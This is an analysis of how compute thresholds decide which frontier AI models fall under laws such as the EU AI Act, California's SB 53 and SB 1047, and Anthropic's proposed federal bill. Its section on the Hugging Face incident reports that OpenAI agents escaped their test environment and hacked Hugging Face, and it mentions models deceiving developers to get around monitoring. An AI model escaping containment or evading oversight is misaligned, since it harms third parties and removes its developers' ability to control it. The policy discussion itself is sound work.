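A recommendation does not change the threshold by itself. A legislator has to introduce a bill, both houses have to pass it, and the governor has to sign it or the Legislature has to override a veto. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first report. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The Legislature can also change the threshold without waiting for a recommendation.

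An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with the Department's yearly report. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes, lists this among several changes made to address opposition. Legislators also dropped independent audits and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. As a result, no state official can apply the law to a dangerous model trained with 9×10^25 operations, or lower the threshold to include it.

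### The power SB 1047 would have created

California's legislature had been willing to delegate more a year earlier. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update two thresholds by regulation by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The thresholds were 10^26 for training a model and 3×10^25 for fine-tuning a model that the law already covered.

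A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

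The agency's task was to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, whether or not they were at the frontier. Among other factors, it had to weigh the compute used to train covered models that seemed likely to cause such harm. That factor would have excluded dangerous models below the threshold, although they would have been the best evidence that the threshold was too high. The bill's separate cost test, which the agency could not change, would also have limited how many models a lower threshold added.

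| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a change | The Commission | Any legislator; the Department of Technology advises yearly | Government Operations Agency, yearly |
| Who decides | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Legislature and the governor | The agency, with the board's approval |
| What the number should track | The state of the art | The frontier of AI development | Significant risk of critical harm |
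| Time needed | Normally three to six months after adoption | About a year after a recommendation, unless urgent | Probably several months of rulemaking |
| If nobody acts | 10^25 stays | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays |

New York and Illinois also set their frontier AI rules by statute, so their legislatures can change the rules by passing another bill. Agreeing on the amendments to New York's RAISE Act took about six months, even with the governor's backing.

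President Biden's 2023 order had the simplest procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could reset the threshold after consulting other members of the government, but this power ended with the order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler thought the threshold should be re-examined at least every couple of months.

### Indexing the number to algorithmic progress

A threshold could also change automatically. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a law could lower the threshold at the same rate:

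T(t) = T₀ ÷ g^t

T₀ is the starting threshold and t is the number of years since. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall in two years to 1.1×10^25 at the low estimate and to 2.8×10^22 at the high one, which is well below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models of any kind.

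SB 1047 could adjust its dollar amounts for inflation because a government office publishes a price index. Nobody publishes an official index of algorithmic progress that could be used to adjust compute thresholds the same way, and Erben and colleagues point out that measuring this progress at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive. They suggest that regulators fund their own ablation studies, which remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution. These studies would still have to extrapolate from small runs, and breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly rather than at a steady yearly rate.

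Legal certainty depends on whether the law fixes g in advance. If the threshold fell by a factor of three every January, companies could calculate it years ahead, though it might drift far from real progress. If a regulator estimated g each year, the threshold would be more accurate but harder to plan for. Frontier training runs take two to six months, and over six months the threshold would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the low estimate and nearly 8 at the high one. A run could therefore begin below the threshold and end above it. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the threshold in force on the day training starts. They would also need a cut-off date to keep a falling threshold from covering old models that pose little risk.

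Indexing cannot lower the threshold forever, because regulators would eventually have to find individual chips rather than data centres. A single H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak performs about 1.2×10^22 operations. The threshold would fall to that level in about eight years at the low estimate and a little over two at the high one.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

Heim and Koessler describe another automatic rule, in which the threshold is a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, such as a tenth. The threshold rises as developers scale up, so the law keeps covering roughly the same group of leading models. The rule doesn't account for better algorithms, which is a serious weakness if the most capable models stop being the largest.

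The rule depends on the compute used in the largest known run, a figure that is usually secret. Suppose a regulator had relied on Vladimir Nesov's estimates and treated Anthropic's Opus 4 series as that run. His original estimate of 3×10^26 FLOP would have put the threshold at 3×10^25, above the example model's total of 2.1×10^25 after simple reinforcement learning. His revised estimate of 7×10^25 would have lowered the threshold to 7×10^24, and the law would have covered the example model even though its developer had done nothing. If Anthropic then completed the run of 1.5×10^27 that Nesov expects, the threshold would rise to 1.5×10^26 and the law would no longer cover the example model.

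The Commission is better placed than California to run such a rule, because providers above the EU threshold have to declare their compute. But companies would need to know the current threshold, and publishing it would let anyone calculate the size of the leader's run by multiplying by ten. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies might disclose information strategically to move the threshold. A company with several models just above it would benefit from announcing one enormous run that raised it. Basing the threshold on the trend across many developers would make it harder for any one of them to move, but would require more data.

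Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to override even an automatic threshold as they learn more about which models are risky.

### Expiry dates

Under an expiry clause, the threshold lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew or replace it, and no technical data is needed to trigger the lapse. Companies know which threshold applies until that date but may have little idea what will follow.

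If lawmakers miss a deadline to update the threshold, either the law's duties end or the old number stays in force. If the duties end, opponents of regulation only have to prevent a vote, and a developer might delay a release until the law has lapsed. If the old number stays, the deadline is little more than a reminder. SB 1047 took the second approach. Its original threshold was set to apply only until 2027, but would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one. The EU instead put a time limit on the Commission's power to change the threshold, which lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

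A legislature could also choose a default that few people want, such as a tenfold lower threshold, to give companies a reason to support a timely decision. In a deadlock, the lower threshold would impose duties on many smaller developers that nobody had meant to regulate.

### Speed, control and lobbying

At the estimated rates of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.8 during the three months that Parliament and the Council normally have to object. It would fall by a factor of roughly 3 to 60 during the year that California would ordinarily need.

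However, the EU's experience suggests that a fast procedure is not enough to get a threshold changed. In the year after governments pressed it for a revision, the Commission left the threshold the same, though it had the power to change it throughout. It had to reconcile governments that wanted lighter duties with its own task of keeping up with the technology, and a different voting rule would not remove that conflict.

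Legislators have a good democratic claim to the decision, because the number determines which companies face costly duties. The EU procedure keeps much of that control by letting elected politicians block a change without voting on every update. Under SB 53, anyone who prefers the current number only has to stop a bill, which is usually easier than passing one. This prevents an agency that might bow to industry pressure from raising the threshold, but it also makes the threshold harder to replace once it no longer covers the frontier.

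Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could build up its own knowledge and respond quickly to a breakthrough. They concede that companies might face unexpected duties, and that a developer could time what it tells the regulator to gain an advantage over competitors. To make changes more predictable, they suggest a minimum period between ordinary adjustments, with an emergency procedure for sudden advances. The regulator could also publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that a company planning a months-long training run could see how the threshold was likely to change. The Commission could do most of this under its existing power, but California would first have to pass another law.

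## Whether the number should go up or down

Those pressing for changes to compute thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them. France, Germany and some companies want a higher threshold in the EU, to spare developers that are no longer near the frontier. Anthropic wants American rules to start at 10^25, a tenth of California's threshold, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

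### The case for a higher number

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Suppose a run of 10^25 operations costs $35 million today, five times Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, and the price of computation falls by 30% a year. In three years the same run would cost $12 million, and many more companies could afford it. The largest developers would be doing bigger runs by then, so a model just above the threshold would be further from the frontier than one is today.

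Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). They expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

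By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, from 12 developers. Models above 10^26 in 2026 are harder to count because neither the EU nor California makes developers publish their compute totals. A count has to rely on outside estimates, and those for Claude were too high. After dividing one estimate by four, Nesov thinks the only Anthropic models above 10^26 are the larger Fable and Mythos models and probably Opus 5.5.

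If outsiders generally overestimate training compute by a factor of four, and runs grow fourfold a year, forecasts based on their estimates are about a year early. Forecasts for 10^25 are less sensitive to this error in one respect, because a model that outsiders estimate at 10^26 would still be above 10^25 after a fourfold correction.

A regulator with 300 models to follow can give each one less attention. Many would be no more capable than models anyone can download, so duties on their developers would do little to stop misuse, because a criminal could use one of those instead. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would keep the workload steadier. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, it covers 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

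### The case for a lower number

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they bring a given capability below the threshold. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their estimate of the gain in algorithmic efficiency is about sixfold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then need:

After one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7×10^25 FLOP

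After two years: 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8×10^24 FLOP

The compute required would fall below California's threshold immediately and below the EU's in about 15 months. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, training such a model would cost about $2 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

The rate is uncertain. Nesov's estimate of a threefold gain from new methods in 2026 would lengthen the 15 months to about two years. Patel and Han's experiments found a 44-fold saving over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year, which would lengthen it to more than three and a half years. But their models were tiny, and they measured only pretraining. All three rates imply moving the threshold in the same direction, and a law that takes a year to amend would be late under any of them.

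These savings also make the largest models better, so they are no reason to lower the threshold in a law aimed only at the frontier. That threshold should rise as the largest runs grow, while the threshold in a law aimed at a particular dangerous capability should fall as efficiency improves. The table starts both thresholds at 10^26 and assumes that the largest runs grow fourfold a year, as they did for most of the period since 2010, while efficiency improves sixfold.

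| Years from now | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs | Threshold that keeps covering the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4×10^26 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6×10^27 | 2.8×10^24 |

After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of nearly 600. If the largest runs stopped growing, the threshold in the middle column would stay at 10^26, but the one in the right-hand column would still fall.

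A capability can also become less dangerous over time. If software companies patch the flaws that a 2026 model could find, a 2028 model of the same strength will do less damage, and the right-hand column should fall more slowly. This is more likely in hacking, where defenders can use the same models, than in biology, where new vaccines and stockpiles take years.

### Anthropic's proposal and the leaked bill

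When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but saw a risk that some powerful models would not be covered. In June 2026 it proposed a threshold ten times lower. Its framework (Anthropic, 2026) would place federal duties on developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that the rules should apply "only" to such models and companies.

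The June framework acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. Until then, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Congressional offices asked what this would look like as a bill, and Anthropic circulated a draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page text defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Department of Commerce would regulate these models, outside evaluators would grade the most powerful ones every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

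Rijo treated the link to Anthropic as unconfirmed because the company's name never appears in the document. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language.

The draft changed who is covered. The framework places no duties on a small company, however much compute it uses. The draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, but it counts anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, as a "frontier developer", whatever the company's size.

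Safety advocates attacked the draft for other reasons. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would not need a licence. States would lose the power to set their own rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

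The lower compute threshold would bring more models under federal law, but the draft could still protect the public less than a stricter law that starts at 10^26. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to block the release of a dangerous model.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows about 10^26

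Sam McCandlish of Anthropic uses California's experience to argue for a lower number. According to McCandlish, the state's review found that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left incidents like the one at Hugging Face out of scope. In that incident, AI agents from OpenAI got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

The law did not cover the hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase need not refer to compute. Under SB 53, a developer has to report an incident only if it concerns a frontier model and counts as a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed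 to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hack that injures nobody could easily fail to meet these criteria, even if the model took 10^27 operations to train.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. If SB 1047 would have covered the hack, that is probably because it defined incidents more broadly, since its compute threshold was no lower than the later bill's.

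The state published its review on 18 November 2026. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
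- The state should be able to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

These recommendations support McCandlish's view that the present law covers too little, but they do not attribute the gap to the 10^26 threshold or propose 10^25 instead. Taken literally, standards for "all AI companies" would go further than Anthropic's proposal because they would need no compute threshold.

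Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations might not have made the Hugging Face hack reportable. When a developer loses control of a model, California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death or bodily injury, and the similar definition in Anthropic's June framework does too. OpenAI does not publish its models' training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model behind the hack would have met the threshold. The hack is good evidence that developers should have to report a wider range of incidents, but it only weakly supports lowering the threshold.

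California may soon change which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, treats its coverage as an open design choice. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature from January to carry out the November recommendations.

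### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, wants a higher number. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his October post, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He accepts that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicts that the draft will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

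Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

The old trend of fourfold growth would have put the largest runs at about 10^27 by now. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26. For those models the gap is less than tenfold. It may be a hundredfold for the next generation, since Nesov expects Anthropic's next large run to use about 1.5×10^27.

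At sixfold a year, algorithmic progress would let small developers make up a hundredfold gap in compute in about two years and seven months, and a tenfold gap in 15 months. A company that trains a model with 10^25 operations today, using the best methods, is roughly 15 months behind one that uses 10^26. Sacks has a fair point about such a company now, because few people thought the leading models of September 2025 could cause a catastrophe. His point will be weaker in early 2028, when 10^25 operations might be enough to match a 10^26 model from today, and a law from Congress would have to cover that period as much as this one.

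"Most of Silicon Valley" looks like an exaggeration if the law covers only companies that train large models from scratch. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found about 2.5 models above 10^25 FLOP for each developer that had trained one. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 would mean about 40 to 120 developers worldwide, whereas Silicon Valley has thousands of start-ups.

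The draft's wording could reach many more. It counts the compute used for the original training run as well as for fine-tuning, so a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, would have a model above the threshold. It is unclear whether that start-up "has trained" a frontier model. If it has, Sacks's prediction becomes quite plausible, and raising the threshold to 10^26 would only postpone the problem until someone released a larger open model. A rule like the European Commission's one-third limit for modifiers would solve most of the problem without changing the threshold.

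Sacks is also right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers. If compliance costs $1 million per model, that is about 3% of the cost of a 10^25 run priced at $35 million, or 14% if the run costs $7 million. For a run ten times as large, the range is 0.3% to 1.4%. Companies that sell in Europe already have to meet the AI Act's duties at 10^25, so some of their costs would not be new. A start-up that serves only American customers would pay the full amount.

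Anthropic's June framework avoids most of this burden because its revenue and spending tests exempt small companies. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against the leaked draft than against the framework that the draft came from.

### Interests on both sides

Anthropic is well above the revenue threshold and already publishes safety reports, so new duties would add relatively little to its workload. They could help it if they also applied to smaller competitors. The draft's limits on state law would also spare it from following several sets of rules. Hashim reads the whole text as a sign that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

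The compute threshold fits that reading less well. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are exempt from California's transparency reports because they took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would defend that threshold, but Anthropic proposed one that would probably bring many of those models under the law. It then published the information that shows how many of them the current law exempts.

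Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups, the companies that a higher threshold would protect. This connection is a reason to check the figures, and the hundredfold gap does not hold for most of Anthropic's recent models. But the argument about fixed costs is sound regardless of his ties to start-ups.

### Models wrongly included and models wrongly left out

California's expert working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The report found static thresholds "both too narrow and too broad", according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm FBM. A threshold can be both at once because some developers use better methods than others.

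Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach with last year's methods. Company A uses those methods to train a model with 5×10^25 FLOP, and the model lacks the capability. Company B's methods are six times as efficient, so the 2×10^25 FLOP it uses are equivalent to 1.2×10^26 FLOP with last year's methods, and its model has the capability. The table shows how three possible thresholds would apply to the two models.

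| Threshold | Company A's harmless model | Company B's dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Rightly left out | Wrongly left out |
| 3×10^25 | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out |
| 10^25 | Wrongly included | Rightly included |

No threshold can classify both models correctly, because the harmless one used more compute than the dangerous one. A compromise between 10^25 and 10^26 can even misclassify both. Sacks is worried about companies like A, and Anthropic about companies like B. Both can be right about the facts and still want opposite changes, because raising the threshold relieves some companies like A but risks missing more like B, and lowering it does the reverse.

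The choice then depends on what each mistake costs. The difference between Kumar and Manning's two forecasts suggests that a threshold of 10^25 would cover very roughly 60 to 160 more models by the end of 2028 than one of 10^26. If covering each model cost $1 million, the total would be $60 million to $160 million. If the only benefit were a chance of preventing one disaster with $1 billion in damage, that chance would have to be above 6% to 16% to justify the lower threshold. For a disaster ten times as large, a chance of about 1% or 2% would be enough. Nobody knows the real chance, and it depends on whether the duties would lead anyone to notice the danger in time.

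A low threshold is easier to defend when complying with it costs less. If a developer only has to tell the regulator that a model exists and describe its tests, covering a harmless model by mistake does little damage. Outside evaluations every 180 days cost much more and would be hard to justify in 2028 for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

It also matters whether anyone can correct a mistake about a particular model. In the EU, Company A could contest the presumption, and the Commission could designate Company B's model regardless of its training compute. SB 53 has neither procedure, so in California Company B's model would stay outside the law until the legislature changed the definition.

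## Triggers that combine compute with cost, revenue or capability

No compute threshold could classify both Company A's harmless model and Company B's dangerous one correctly, so some lawmakers have added a second test. If a model must meet both tests, the law covers fewer models than it would with the compute threshold alone, and if meeting either is enough, it covers more.

Suppose each test misjudges 20% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the law joins them with "and", it misses a dangerous model whenever either test does, and wrongly includes a harmless one only when both tests are wrong:

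Dangerous models missed: 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

Harmless models included: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If the law joins them with "or", the two percentages swap.

In practice, though, other tests often misclassify the same models as a compute threshold. Company B's efficient model used little compute, so it was also cheap to train, and a cost test would miss it too. A second test corrects a compute threshold's errors only if it correctly classifies the models that the threshold gets wrong.

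### Training cost

California's SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain that legislators added the cost test because critics expected many non-frontier models to pass 10^26 operations as compute got cheaper. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the developer estimates the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training starts, so a company that owned its chips could not have used its lower internal costs. Salaries and data did not count.

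A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of their peak speed. At $2 an hour, it costs $140 million, twice Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate. SB 1047's cost test would have exempted such a run only if the price fell below $1.42 an hour, or if the developer trained in an 8-bit number format, which doubles the chips' peak speed and could halve the cost to $70 million. The bill could therefore have covered one model and exempted another trained with the same number of operations.

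The cost test would also have exempted larger runs over time. If the price starts at $2 and falls by 30% a year, $100 million buys:

- 7.1×10^25 FLOP at the start
- 1.0×10^26 FLOP after one year
- 2.1×10^26 FLOP after three years

From the second year on, the cost test would set the effective threshold, which would rise by about 43% a year even before the bill's inflation adjustment. That would spare companies that could afford a large run only because chips had become cheaper. But better algorithms also make a dangerous model cheaper to train, and because a model must meet both the compute and cost tests to be covered, the cost test can only exempt such models.

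New York's 2025 bill used the same $100 million test, along with a $5 million test for distilled models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that concern about DeepSeek's R1 prompted the distillation clause. It argues that developers may find other ways to make small, powerful models, and that the clause would not cover those models.

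New York's amended law seems to have dropped both cost tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York, California and Illinois share the same compute and revenue thresholds, and CSIS agrees that New York adopted California's criteria. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still lists a $100 million compute cost for New York, perhaps from the earlier version.

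Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys 3.6×10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. The bill would therefore cover many efficient models from large developers that SB 53 misses. According to CSIS, the Michigan bill was not close to passing in mid-2026.

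The $100 million part of Michigan's test could also count work leading up to a model. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS points out that the company ran hundreds of experiments before the final training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a rule that counts only the final run or leaves out discarded branches. A yearly company total is harder to reduce this way, because dropping an experiment from one model's account doesn't remove it from the company's spending.

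### Revenue

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed limiting this to companies that also had more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening small start-ups. Anthropic had just used the same figure in its own proposal. A company below the revenue threshold would have had none of the bill's duties for large developers, regardless of what models it trained.

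By September, legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the changes addressing opponents' concerns. They had also given basic duties to every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, so revenue now determines only whether a company has heavier ones. The table gives the main duties in the September text.

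| Frontier developers of any size | Only those with revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish summaries of each model's catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months |
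| Do not retaliate against protected whistleblowers | Give those employees an anonymous way to report dangers |

The revenue threshold may not have exempted any developer yet. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, which put only three models above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both companies expected billions of dollars in revenue. The threshold matters more for later entrants, particularly in Illinois, where companies above it must pay for an independent audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law and New York's amended law take effect on 1 January 2027.

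A well-funded start-up can stay below SB 53's revenue threshold because money from investors is not revenue. The threshold also applies to the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up that raises $2 billion, trains a model above 10^26 operations and earns its first $1 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until 2028. By then it may have sold the model for a year without having to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal avoids most of this problem by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

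Triggers based on revenue or spending don't help with a leaked model, because whoever obtains the weights can run it without having trained or sold anything. The original developer's duties don't control the copies either. Under SB 53's September text, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, a condition that the July version did not include. A developer may therefore not have to report a theft while there is still time to prevent harm.

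### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might become at least as dangerous as the ones it covered. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. DATUREX's *Recital 113*, which reproduces text from the Act's preamble, describes these alerts as a way to bring overlooked models to the AI Office's attention.

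Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summarises the main criteria:

- the number of parameters and the size of the dataset
- the estimated cost, time or energy used in training
- benchmark results and other evaluations of capability
- the model's reach in the EU market, for instance at least 10,000 registered business users, or its number of registered end users

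These criteria can conflict. A distilled model may have excellent benchmark results despite having few parameters and a low training cost, while a mediocre model may have millions of users. The Annex gives no formula for weighing the criteria, so the Commission has considerable discretion and developers get less warning than they do from a compute threshold.

Providers can rebut the presumption above 10^25 as soon as they notify the Commission, but they can ask it to reassess a designation only after six months and with new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so a designated model may no longer be exceptional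 by the time its provider can request a reassessment.

By early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold, and no sign of the public list of models with systemic risk that the Act requires (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The Commission could enforce the rules only from August, and its evaluation unit had 36 people just before then, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can build on work by the Joint Research Centre (2025), which brought together outside experts to develop methods for deciding when a model poses systemic risk.

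Designation based on capability usually comes late because a full evaluation needs a finished model. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can impose duties but can't recall the copies. Evaluation results can also be disputed. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and when to stop testing, involves choices that providers don't have to disclose as such. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy wouldn't settle a dispute about a particular model, but the Commission could see whether a low score came from a weak model or a short test.

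California considered a much weaker version of this power. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required the Attorney General to send the Legislature a proposal if the office found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The proposal had to address that risk, but the Attorney General could not extend the law to those developers without new legislation. CSIS calls this procedure slower than the EU's but more democratic. Legislators removed the provision before the final vote.

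### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies rather than particular models. The trigger might be a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier AI. US insurance and financial services regulators already oversee whole companies, partly because risky products in those industries change quickly.

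Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A law that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered the model regardless of how much compute its training used. They also point out that AI products increasingly combine several models with other software and heavy inference, so the risk may not come from any one model. Further risks can come from how a company protects its secret algorithms or guards against sabotage by its own staff.

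A company-based trigger would also avoid a problem that automated research creates for compute thresholds. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to regulate the successor because its predecessor was regulated, and whether it matters how much human researchers contributed. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but expect states to answer them differently. A law that covers the company would apply to the successor regardless of the answers.

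Anthropic's figures from 2026 strengthen the case for a spending trigger. The company would far exceed such a trigger, but SB 53 requires no transparency report for most of the models Anthropic released that year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose relying mainly on capability triggers, at least for now. They see early regulation largely as a way for the public and the government to learn which dangers are real, so they think a law that took effect only after people agreed on those dangers would come too late.

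A company-based law still has to specify what its duties apply to. A large developer may train hundreds of models in a year, most of them small experiments, and testing every one would waste effort. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements will concern particular models, so the law may still use compute or capability to select which of a company's models are covered. The law would also need a firm definition of AI research spending, as would a cap on capabilities research. It would miss a developer that built highly capable models with little money.

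### The California experts' case for several kinds of threshold

The California working group was wary of thresholds based on the developer because of that last weakness. Its report observes that small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also had few employees compared with large businesses. A huge company in another industry could exceed a limit on staff or revenue while only experimenting with AI.

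The objection is strongest against ordinary measures of company size. SB 53 avoids the second problem by combining revenue with compute, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. A test based on AI research spending would also avoid the problem, because it would leave out the rest of the company's business. The working group and Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore disagree less than they first appear to, although a low-spending developer like DeepSeek remains a problem for any spending test.

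The working group distinguishes four kinds of threshold:

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training |
| The cost of development | Training compute, or what it costs | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on finding software vulnerabilities | After development |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

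The group advises legislators to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose. To protect start-ups, they can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If the concern is criminal misuse, evaluations of the relevant abilities fit better, and if it is disruption across society, the number of users is a better measure. Because one law may have several of these purposes, the group rejects relying on a single measure. It would not use training compute alone, but accepts it as an easy first filter.

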